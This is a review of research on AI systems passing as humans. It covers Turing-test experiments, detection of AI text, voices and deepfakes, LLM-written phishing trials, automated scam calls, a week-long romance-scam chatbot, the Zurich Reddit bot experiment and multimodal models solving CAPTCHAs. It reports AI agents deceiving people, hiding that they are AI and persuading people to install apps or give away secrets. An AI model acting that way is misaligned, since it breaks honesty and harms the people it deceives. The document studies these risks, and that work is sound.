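Douceur, a Microsoft researcher, proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions. This weakness affects defences based on cost as well as those based on vouching.

In the proof, participants know one another only through messages. To show directly that they are separate, two participants must do something that one could not, such as solving two hard computing puzzles in the time one machine needs to solve one. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as 1,000 participants. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or the attacker can retake it under new names and create unlimited false identities. Websites hand out CAPTCHAs one at a time, so a single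 patient person can pass as any number of visitors.

Requiring other participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this. If each new identity needs ten participants to vouch for it, an attacker who gets ten false identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Even a weak attacker can get several accepted if honest participants run their checks at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, he can show a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest participants.

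Douceur opens with a remark by Judith Donath, who studied online identity, that people can have as many electronic personas as they have "time and energy to create". Time used to be a fairly strict limit, since everyone has the same number of hours in a day and an attacker who wanted more had to hire staff. A model that can keep up the conversations largely removes that limit. The attacker instead needs computing power, or the money to rent it, and people have very unequal amounts of both.

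The theorem applies to both bots and hired staff, and it does not estimate how many false identities real attackers create. It also assumes that no authority exists, whereas most platforms rely on some form of authority, such as the phone company that issues a number. An authority alone is not enough, however. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate, and that in practice this requires a manual or in-person check.

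## Experiments on whether people can tell a machine from a person

People who get a message from a stranger usually have to judge the words, photograph or voice for themselves, because they have no detector and no long history of posts to analyse. Researchers have tested how well people can tell a machine from a person this way, most often with typed conversation.

Many of these tests derive from the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the usual modern version, now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to pick the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't do this reliably. Some accounts base a pass mark on Turing's remark that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure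 was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the test.

### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Participants alternated between interrogating and serving as the human witness, so the machines competed with people who wanted to be recognised as human. The median game contained eight messages.

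These results first appeared in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The version published in the journal PNAS in May 2026 added a 15-minute experiment with 205 more Prolific workers, for a total of 489 participants. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

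| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

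The persona was an instruction to play an introverted young person. The other versions received only the aim of passing for human and some background, such as recent news. Without a persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell from 73% to 36%, and GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s. Bergen comments in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take. This limitation gives potential victims little protection, because a fraudster can supply the character, as the scam compounds already did for their human workers.

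### Why 73% is not a perfect imitation

A perfect imitation would score 50%, because interrogators could only guess. At 73%, interrogators must have noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who knew this and chose the witness who seemed less human as the real person would be right 73% of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues' formula implies that a score of 73% requires a total variation distance above 0.26 between the human and machine conversations, if the conversations are independent.

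Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If both witnesses were real people, interrogators might well prefer one of them. A machine can likewise win by fitting people's expectations better than most humans do. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI. Win rates therefore depend partly on what people currently believe about machines, and could change even if the machines do not. A victim who trusts such a bot is still fooled, but software may be able to read correctly the differences that people misread.

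Scores near 50% also need careful interpretation. Interrogators took LLaMa-3.1 for the person in 56% of games, but that combines 65% among Prolific workers with 45% among students. The student figure comes from only 108 games, so the true rate could be from about 36% to 55%, and the students may have done slightly better than chance. They did better than the Prolific workers against every machine, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about life on campus. Random guessing would also produce 50%, but interrogators picked the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so most of them weren't guessing.

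When an interrogator meets only one witness, the share of machines judged human should be compared with the share of real people judged human, not with 50%, because people tend to answer "human". In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), participants judged GPT-4 human in 54% of five-minute chats and real people human in 67%. Despite the title, they could tell the two apart a little, and would have been right about 56% of the time with equal numbers of people and machines.

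### Longer chats and better judges

The five-minute conversations were short, and the interrogators had no training. The 15-minute experiment partly addresses the first limitation. Interrogators could not stop early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. The experiment used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators still failed to identify either GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1 more often than chance, although they recognised ELIZA 83% of the time.

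It is less clear whether the extra time helped. GPT-5's 59% can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 76%, since they are different models. LLaMa-3.1 had the same persona both times, and its score among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, but a drop of that size could be due to chance.

People have longer than 15 minutes to detect a romance scammer, and Jones and Bergen suggest tests that last hours. In an earlier experiment, described in the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, people and bots discussed politics on a private Mastodon server in three rounds of four days each, with a different LLM behind the bots in each round. The participants knew that some accounts were bots, but when asked to identify them afterwards, they were wrong 58% of the time. However, the group discussion gave them less opportunity to question a suspect than a private chat would have.

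The objection about untrained judges still applies to the 15-minute experiment. Participants' age, knowledge of LLMs and use of chatbots had no consistent effect on their accuracy, which is some evidence that ordinary familiarity doesn't help. But Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts or let participants practise with feedback, and they suggest both for future work.

Many interrogators also asked questions that a machine can easily answer. They made small talk in 61% of games, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators who typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions were right most often, but few people tried this, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

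*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested in Finland whether a smaller language helps its speakers spot a machine, since models have less text in it to learn from. The prediction, made in advance, was that judges would beat chance. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. These results give no sign of a large advantage for the judges, but 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate one.

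### What software finds in the same conversations

Jones and Bergen published their transcripts, so others can check whether the machines left any trace. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked software to pick the human witness in each of 557 pairs of these conversations. The original interrogators had been right about 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78% and GPT-5.5 76%. Most of the conversations must therefore have contained usable signs of a machine that people missed.

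Giving the machine a persona to play also fooled the LLM judges. Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped from 96% to 59%, and the human interrogators' from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, which relies on how probable the wording is under a language model, was barely affected. But it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, whose text does not come from a language model, whereas both LLMs recognised ELIZA every time.

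These results overstate how well the same tools would work on a platform, where conversations don't arrive in pairs with exactly one machine in each. GPTZero's accuracy was 77% when it classified single conversations. The judges were also newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' output.

A judge may fail to tell a machine's text from a person's because the two don't differ or because the judge misses the difference. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these explanations. More than 3,800 participants read short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by a person's answer and an LLM's answer to the same question. Some participants had to pick the machine's answer and others the person's. The researchers scored how well they could tell the answers apart on a sensitivity scale where 0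 means guessing.

People scored 1.36 at finding GPT-4's answers and 0.77 at finding GPT-5's. When they looked for the person's answer instead, they scored 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks when it acted as the judge. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still separated human answers from GPT-5's with about 93% accuracy, down from 98% for GPT-4's.

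GPT-5's answers were thus somewhat more human than GPT-4's, but software could still use most of the clues that set them apart from people's answers. People had relied heavily on length to spot GPT-4, whose answers ran long, and length was a much weaker clue with GPT-5.

### Chatbots as interrogators

Reading a finished transcript is easier to automate than deciding what to ask. *When machines judge humanness*, a paper in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, tested seven chatbots as judges, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions before giving a verdict and a probability that the participant was human. The chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests, according to an October story about the paper, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026).

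The paper counts 238 tests. According to the German news report *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026), the human participants were 20 members of the research group. Seven judges each questioning 20 people would account for the 140 tests without an AI participant. The machines received either a minimal or a detailed instruction to pass for human. The judges identified as machines 6.1% of those given the minimal instruction, which is consistent with 3 out of 49, and none of those given the detailed one.

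Three out of 98 is a detection rate of 3%, which a judge could get by calling almost everyone human. A worse problem is that the chatbots gave the machines, on average, an 88% chance of being human and the real people 78%. Requiring a higher probability for a verdict of "human" would not help, because it would probably reject more people than machines. The judges most often based their verdicts on whether a personality seemed authentic or emotions seemed genuine, and an LLM can write convincingly about both.

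All seven judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models do better, at least on transcripts. In Hager and colleagues' test, GPT-4 performed at chance, Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 60%, and Opus 4.6 reached 78%. The same caution applies to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?*, which reported in November 2026 that people are more reliable than chatbots at telling human text from AI text, because its seven models included ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-3. Even the newer judges did little better than chance against a persona.

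### Comments and captions

People reading text online often can't question whoever wrote it. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) is the preprint of a large study of such cases, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October 2026. According to Harvard D3, a business research institute, the researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI models and showed them to 1,916 human judges. The tasks ranged from reading conversations to naming the objects in a picture.

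According to a Russian news report, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), judges who read conversations correctly identified the human side 66% of the time and the machine side 47% of the time. With photo captions, the rates were 67% and 46%. Fairly simple classifiers did better than the judges on most tasks.

Being able to ask questions made a large difference with an early model. In ten live conversations, judges always told GPT-3.5 Turbo from a person, partly because it sometimes refused to answer and typed at a different speed. In a follow-up with 28 people, the researchers used a Llama 3 model with its safety restrictions switched off, and judges were no longer always right. This also suggests that some of the signs that reveal a chatbot come from how its provider set it up rather than from limits on what it can imitate.

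A 2026 game from Surfshark, a company that sells online privacy software, comes closer to what a social-media user sees. Players had two minutes to find ten bot comments in a simulated comment section. On average, the 710 players found 58% of the bots, and 66% of the comments they flagged were from bots.

This is weak evidence about people in general. The players were visitors to a design exhibition in Milan who chose to play and agreed to share their results, and almost half were in their twenties. The "generational cliff" that Surfshark reports at the age of 40 rests on about 50 players aged 41 to 50 and a similar number over 50. Surfshark attributes players' worse results on women's rights than on data centres to emotion, but the comments on women's rights may have been harder to classify. The company has an interest in people feeling unable to protect themselves online. Without the number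 of human comments on the screen, readers can't convert the 66% into a false-alarm rate or compare it with guessing.

### Faces, voices and video

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, a standard reference, Nightingale and Farid (2022) showed 315 participants 128 faces each, half of them made by Nvidia's StyleGAN2 generator. Participants were right 48% of the time, with no bias towards either answer. Another 223 people rated the faces' trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, giving synthetic faces an average of 4.82 and real ones 4.48. This small difference favours fraudsters, and faces from newer generators are unlikely to be easier to spot.

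In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played participants pairs of short recordings and asked whether the speaker was the same. Participants took a clone and the real voice it copied for the same person about 80% of the time. Asked whether a voice was real or synthetic, they recognised synthetic voices only about 60% of the time.

Machines that hold spoken conversations have been easier to detect. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine. They also mistook 30% of the dialogues between two people for dialogues with a machine, so part of that success came from a readiness to suspect machines. Overall they were right 73% of the time, against 63% for the best of nine AI judges and 45% for the average one. A conversation has timing and turn-taking that a short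 clip lacks. The participants in Figueiredo and colleagues' scam calls had noticed the pauses before each reply, a clue that faster systems would remove.

In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) asked 210 people to pick out deepfake videos. The participants could not do this reliably, were more likely to mistake a deepfake for a real video than the reverse, and overestimated their own ability. They watched recorded clips, so they could not ask the person on screen to turn their head or pick something up, as a suspicious person can on a live call.

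*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The ranking is uncertain because the studies used generators of different ages and the uncertainty range for every medium includes 50%. Accuracy can also vary more within a medium than between media. People are close to guessing on a face, a caption or a few seconds of speech, but in typed conversation their accuracy ranges from 83% against ELIZA to 27% against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

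### Practice and warnings

Training helps a little with faces. Nightingale and Farid taught 219 new participants what to look for and told them after each face whether they had been right. Accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Accuracy did not improve further from the first half of the faces to the second, so the benefit seems to have come from the initial lesson, not from practice. In the papers that Diel and colleagues pooled, methods such as training and AI assistance brought accuracy to about 65%.

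There is less evidence for text, and it is less direct. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not human ones, and that frequent use made no difference with GPT-4. Any lesson about text may also go out of date quickly. Someone who had learned to distrust long answers would have done well at spotting GPT-4's answers, but much less well with GPT-5's.

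Warning people appears to help less than teaching them. In *Fooled twice*, neither raising awareness of deepfakes nor paying for correct answers improved accuracy. A warning can make people say "fake" more often without making them more accurate. The judges who read conversations in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study caught 47% of machines and wrongly flagged 34% of people. If a warning raised both rates by 20 points, they would catch 67% and flag 54%, and with equal numbers of people and machines their overall accuracy would stay the same. The extra suspicion could still help someone about to send money, because checking with the bank takes a few minutes and works whether the caller is a machine or a person.

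## Experiments on whether people are taken in by AI-written messages and calls

People in a Turing test know they may be talking to a machine and try to detect it, but the target of a fraud usually has no such warning. The fraud works if the target clicks the link, reads out the password or installs the app, whether or not they have thought about who wrote the message. Researchers therefore send people simulated attacks and count how many comply.

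### Matching the experts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited mainly through universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails for a study and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

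The control group got a reworked spam email that mentioned a research seminar, and 11.5% clicked its link. Another group got an invitation to join research projects, which human experts had written using established rules of persuasion, and 54.2% clicked. For the fully automated emails, GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write an individual email, and 53.8% clicked. In the last group, a person could correct the profile or the email before it went out, and the click rate was only slightly higher, at 56.0%.

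We learn little about AI from its emails beating the control, because almost any email aimed at students would probably do better than reworked spam. The comparison with the experts' emails is more informative, but it is based on only 13 clicks against 14. With groups this small, the true click rate for the AI emails could be more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts'.

The experts also wrote a single email for everyone in their group, whereas the software researched each person. In the trial, individually targeted AI emails did about as well as one good email written for students in general. The trial didn't compare them with emails that experts had researched and written for each recipient.

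Heiding and colleagues saw rapid progress since an earlier trial with 112 people. In that trial, GPT-4's emails got clicks from 37% of recipients and emails written by an expert method got clicks from 74%, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024). In the later trial, both rates were 54%, a rise of 17 points for the AI emails and a fall of 20 for the human ones. The two trials used different emails and different people.

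Building the software took about 260 hours, which Heiding and colleagues price at $16,120. This set-up cost, F in the profit formula, pays off only over many targets. They calculate that AI emails become more profitable than expert ones at around 5,000 targets, the headcount of a medium-sized company. The fraudster needs between about 2,900 and 54,000 targets to make any profit, depending on what share of clicks lead to a payment. The researchers found no credible figure for that share, so they borrowed rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from legitimate online marketing.

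The 5,000 figure also depends on counting 30 minutes of the human expert's time for every target. The team needed about 34 minutes to research and write an individual email by hand, but no participant received such an email. The 54.2% comes from a text written once for the whole group. If half an hour of work is spread over 25 recipients at the Russian wage used for the threshold, the expert costs about 12 cents per target. The AI email costs 14 cents, so the software would never recover its development cost. Heiding and colleagues reply that one email would not suit a larger, more varied group. That seems right, but then the 54.2% would not apply to that group either.

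### Thousands of employees

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails during a large public university's routine phishing exercises, which reached 9,129 employees. The emails appeared to come from inside the university, as they do when an attacker has taken over a colleague's account. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. Overall, 12.15% of recipients clicked the link in GPT-4's emails and 10.92% in the professional's, a gap that could be due to chance.

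The story in the email affected clicks much more than whether GPT-4 or the professional wrote it. A request from the recipient's own supervisor got clicks from 21.3% of people when GPT-4 wrote it and 21.7% when the professional did. An offer of remote work got under 5% for both. GPT-4 did clearly better only with an email about glasses for a solar eclipse, at 10.3% against 6.7%, and it may just have happened to write one good email. Thousands of people took part, but the experiment used only six emails, which is very few for comparing two authors.

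Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, had software write a different email to each recipient. They started with only the email addresses of staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Small open models read up to five web pages about each person, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed the message. Of 3,310 recipients, 10.0% clicked. A security researcher then did the same by hand for 100 people, with five minutes to read and two to write for each, and 24.2% clicked.

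A person with seven minutes did more than twice as well as the software. But the models were weak, because the researchers had chosen ones that run on a single graphics card. They assumed an attacker would avoid commercial services to maintain secrecy. In a small side test, ChatGPT compiled better profiles.

Two generic emails, one written by GPT-4o and one by hand, had click rates of 3.7% and 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the web search had found nothing, and these people clicked less. Among staff about whom it had found something, generic emails had an average click rate of about 6%, and personalised emails had somewhat less than twice that.

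More information about the target did not make the emails more effective either. People with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of everyone else and barely above their own rate for generic ones. With more material, the models paraphrased more and strayed further from the profile. Mistakes may also matter. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey about AI-written emails with four levels of workplace detail, assumes that a wrong or unusual detail can expose the deception.

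Together, the trials suggest that models do about as well as people who write one email for many recipients, but worse than people who write to each recipient separately.

| Trial | AI-written emails clicked | Human-written emails clicked | What the human wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 53.8% | 54.2% | One email for the group |
| Bethany and colleagues | 12.2% | 10.9% | One email per story |
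| Czybik and colleagues, generic | 3.7% | 4.1% | One email for everybody |
| Czybik and colleagues, personalised | 10.0% | 24.2% | A separate email for each person |

The settings differ too much to compare rates between rows. The Braunschweig staff, for instance, had received a notice about the exercise a week before the first email. Czybik and colleagues also cite a trial by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients in several organisations, in which click rates passed 30%, particularly at smaller companies.

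### From a click to a loss

In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 44% of those who clicked the link went on to enter data on the page it opened, whether a person or an AI had written the email. About half of the clickers entered data after the supervisor's email, but fewer than a quarter did after the job offer, perhaps because many had only been curious. Click counts therefore overstate the success of some attacks more than others.

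Afterwards, 34 of the people who had entered data answered a questionnaire. The email's internal address had done the most to persuade them to trust it, and that address did not depend on what either author wrote.

Both universities let the test emails bypass their spam filters, so the click rates don't account for emails that a filter would have blocked. There may be few of these. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the Braunschweig filter, it flagged one.

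Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve of the volunteers (11%) clicked the link. The paper describes them as compromised, although the link led only to an explanation of the study.

The trial can't show whether AI made the deception easier, because it had no human-written emails for comparison. The seniors' click rate of 11%, against 54% for the students, doesn't mean that older people are more careful. The seniors' emails were much less personal, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

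### Secrets over the phone

The experiment with automated calls by Figueiredo and colleagues came closer to measuring an actual loss, because it tested whether participants would give away confidential information. Each of the 240 participants played a company secretary and took three calls, two of them harmless. In the other, the software posed as an IT specialist asking for the secretary's password, a personnel officer asking for a social security number, or the head of a partner company asking for the chief executive's direct phone number. Overall, 52% of participants gave the information away.

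The strongest warning cut the rate at which secretaries gave the information away by more than half, compared with no warning. Warnings had a much smaller effect on people judging deepfakes, possibly because that task was harder. People have to notice something wrong with the video to spot a deepfake, while the secretaries only had to remember not to give out passwords, whoever was calling. Of the 116 who did not give the information away, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email to the company's general address.

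A real secretary has more to lose than the participants did, and participants who were told to be professional may have been more obliging than they would be at work. But the software had only their names, whereas a real fraudster might know much more about them.

The experiment didn't compare these calls with the same calls made by people, so it can't show whether the software did better or worse than a practised fraudster. It does show that the voices were good enough for the purpose. Even after learning that the callers were software, 68% of participants rated the conversations as realistic.

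### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues directly compared software with people in a study of romance scams. They asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was the software agent with daily summaries described earlier. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The chats stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

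The agent succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partner with 18%. On standard questionnaires, the volunteers also reported trusting the agent more than the human partner, and they had sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One volunteer called the agent a very good listener, and another described its company as "almost addictive".

The 46% and 18% represent ten people and four people, so chance could explain a good part of the difference. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners were amateurs who chatted as part of their regular jobs and lacked a compound worker's months of practice. Installing a free app also risks far less than handing over one's savings. Because the rules required daily chats, the experiment left out the stage at which many real targets stop replying.

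The experiment is better evidence that software can pass for a person for a week. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, volunteers accepted its apology for being forgetful. Some volunteers had doubts, usually because the agent seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. Asking the agent outright whether it was an AI would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues put five such questions to three commercial models playing the character, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers revealed that it came from an AI.

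Yet when the researchers told the volunteers that one of the two partners had been software, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Alternatively, the signs may have been there all week, but the volunteers had no reason to look for them. If so, an agent can deceive people for days even if they could readily tell it from a person once prompted to look.

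### Persuading people who had not agreed to take part

Volunteers know they are in a study, even if they don't know its real purpose. A team at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, it posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). They posted more than 1,700 comments in the forum, which had 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

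The bots posed as rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, and Black people opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had a separate model look for signs of age, race, gender, location and politics in the posting histories of users the bots were answering, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

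On this forum, users award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, reported that the team's AI-written comments earned deltas three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments, many of which took little effort. The team did not have people answer the same posts with the same research into the reader and the same freedom to invent a life story, so the result can't separate the model's skill at arguing from the advantage of lying. A delta is also a public gesture on a forum that encourages people to change their minds, and it doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted.

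The forum's moderators told its members about the study in April 2025, in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules against AI-generated comments, but argued that the topic's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind". The moderators answered that others had already studied the risk extensively, and that "it is not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". The university stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit announced legal demands against the researchers.

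The moderators were at least partly right, since researchers have been able to measure whether AI can out-argue people without secretly entering a forum. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, also includes the human comparison that the Zurich experiment lacked. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, AI systems competed with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. People gave real money, so this result does not depend on what they say they would do.

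Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of information an AI can supply quickly. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts who had received coaching matched it. A bot that poses as a person also has to write at a believable pace. The agent in the romance experiment split its replies into short messages and imitated typing delays, which would have removed much of this advantage in a debate. It seems to have won trust by being attentive instead.

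## Tests of AI models on CAPTCHAs

A bot's operator usually needs an account before the bot can write to anybody, and many websites require newcomers to solve a CAPTCHA to open one. Because a CAPTCHA has a right answer, researchers can measure how often a model solves it much more exactly than how often a model passes for a person in conversation.

### Security that rests on an unsolved problem

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces CAPTCHAs to a 2003 paper in which Luis von Ahn and three co-authors proposed basing a website's security on a task that no program can yet do. Cryptographers similarly base codes on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly, such as factoring a huge number. Anyone who wants to automate the test must first solve the AI problem behind it, so a successful attack at least advances AI research.

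The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because factoring may stay hard for everybody, while a CAPTCHA has to be easy for people. A way to solve it therefore exists, and software may find it.

The first CAPTCHAs showed warped letters that the text-recognition software of the time could not read. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published an attack on one of them in 2003. Neural networks later read such letters better than people do, according to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Websites switched to grids of photographs in which the visitor clicks on, say, every traffic light, and image-recognition networks learned to do that too. Companies such as Arkose Labs then introduced logic puzzles in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons. A network that only names objects can't follow a new rule, but a multimodal LLM processes the picture and the instruction together.

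Software already matched or beat people on some CAPTCHAs before multimodal LLMs were common. In 2023, Andrew Searles and colleagues found that people were 50% to 85% accurate on types of CAPTCHA that earlier automated attacks had solved with 85% to 100% accuracy, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). Those attacks generally needed software trained for one kind of puzzle, whereas multimodal LLMs need no such training.

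### Eighteen kinds of puzzle

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, gave multimodal LLMs 378 puzzles of 18 types. They count seven models, two of which are GPT-5.1 at different reasoning-effort settings. Each model received the picture and the instruction and returned an answer, such as a number or a pair of coordinates, without operating a web page.

On average, the models solved 42.3% of the puzzles on the first try. Rewording the instructions raised this only to 43.4%. GPT-5 did best, at about 61%.

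The results behind these averages differed sharply by type of CAPTCHA. Eleven types, mostly ones that require recognising or matching things, had average scores above 40%, while six had average scores below 20%. In those six, the visitor must click icons in a given order, put a dot at the end of a path, click the largest region, turn an object to a given direction, select every square that contains an object, or add up dice.

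GPT-5's written reasoning shows where some failures arose. In one puzzle, it correctly described how to follow the path but then gave a point more than 700 pixels from the end. In another, it added up the dice to 92 when the answer was 69. Giving it two solved examples raised its score from 0% to 50% on rotation and from 10% to 25% on clicking in order, though with about 20 puzzles per type, the second rise is only about three puzzles. On selecting squares, GPT-5 did worse with the examples because it described the example picture instead of the one it had to solve.

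### Several tries and the price of a pass

Most websites allow more than one attempt. If a model solves a share p of puzzles at the first try, its chance of passing at least once in k tries is

Success@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 60% chance of passing each attempt (p = 0.6) and three attempts (k = 3) fails all three 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so it gets through about 94% of the time. With p = 0.1 and three attempts, it still gets through 27% of the time.

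The formula assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. This is reasonable if the website sets a fresh random puzzle each time, but a model that sees the same picture again may well repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues also let GPT-5 keep its earlier reasoning and told it whether each attempt had passed. On nine hard types, it succeeded within three tries 24.4% of the time, compared with the 21.0% the formula predicts, but with only five sessions per type, the difference means little.

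Wang and colleagues put GPT-5's cost at less than 10 cents per solved puzzle for the easy types. Commercial services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs charge 0.5 to 2 cents, and their workers get 80% to 90% right at the first try, so a solved puzzle costs at most 2.5 cents. At those prices, AI gave attackers little they could not already buy from these services, possibly for less.

With GPT-5, each success on the hard types cost 10 to 100 times as much, so the price advantage of hired people was even larger. A puzzle that no model can solve may therefore add only a few cents to an attacker's costs. This could change as models get cheaper. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimate, a cost of 10 cents would fall to less than 1 cent. Some solving services already combine models with human workers.

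### Newer models and newer puzzles

Liu and colleagues tested slightly newer models on the older puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that required finding a particular animal. On Bingo, in which the visitor swaps two tiles to complete a line, leading models solved 80% to 90% of the puzzles.

The researchers then designed 27 new types of CAPTCHA and tested them on web agents working in a real browser. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and five others solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. People with a background in computer science solved 98.8%.

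The cost of attacking these puzzles depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 attempted 135 puzzles for $3,122 and solved eight, at about $390 per solved puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 for $6.50 and solved 3.2% of them, at about 40 cents per solved puzzle. Liu and colleagues cite the GPT-5.2 bill to argue that attacks would be financially ruinous, but an attacker could use the cheaper model. Against that attacker, a limit on attempts would protect a website better than the price does. At 3.2% per try, three tries give a 9% chance of passing.

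### Five proposed human advantages

Liu and colleagues propose that people are better than web agents at five things, and they built their puzzles around them.

People understand the structure of a scene, so in a mirror puzzle they can judge whether a reflection matches an object. AI agents often misread depth, reflections and shadows.

People also combine what they see over time. Some of the puzzles hide a shape in visual noise so that it appears only when the picture moves. An agent that examines one screenshot at a time therefore cannot see it.

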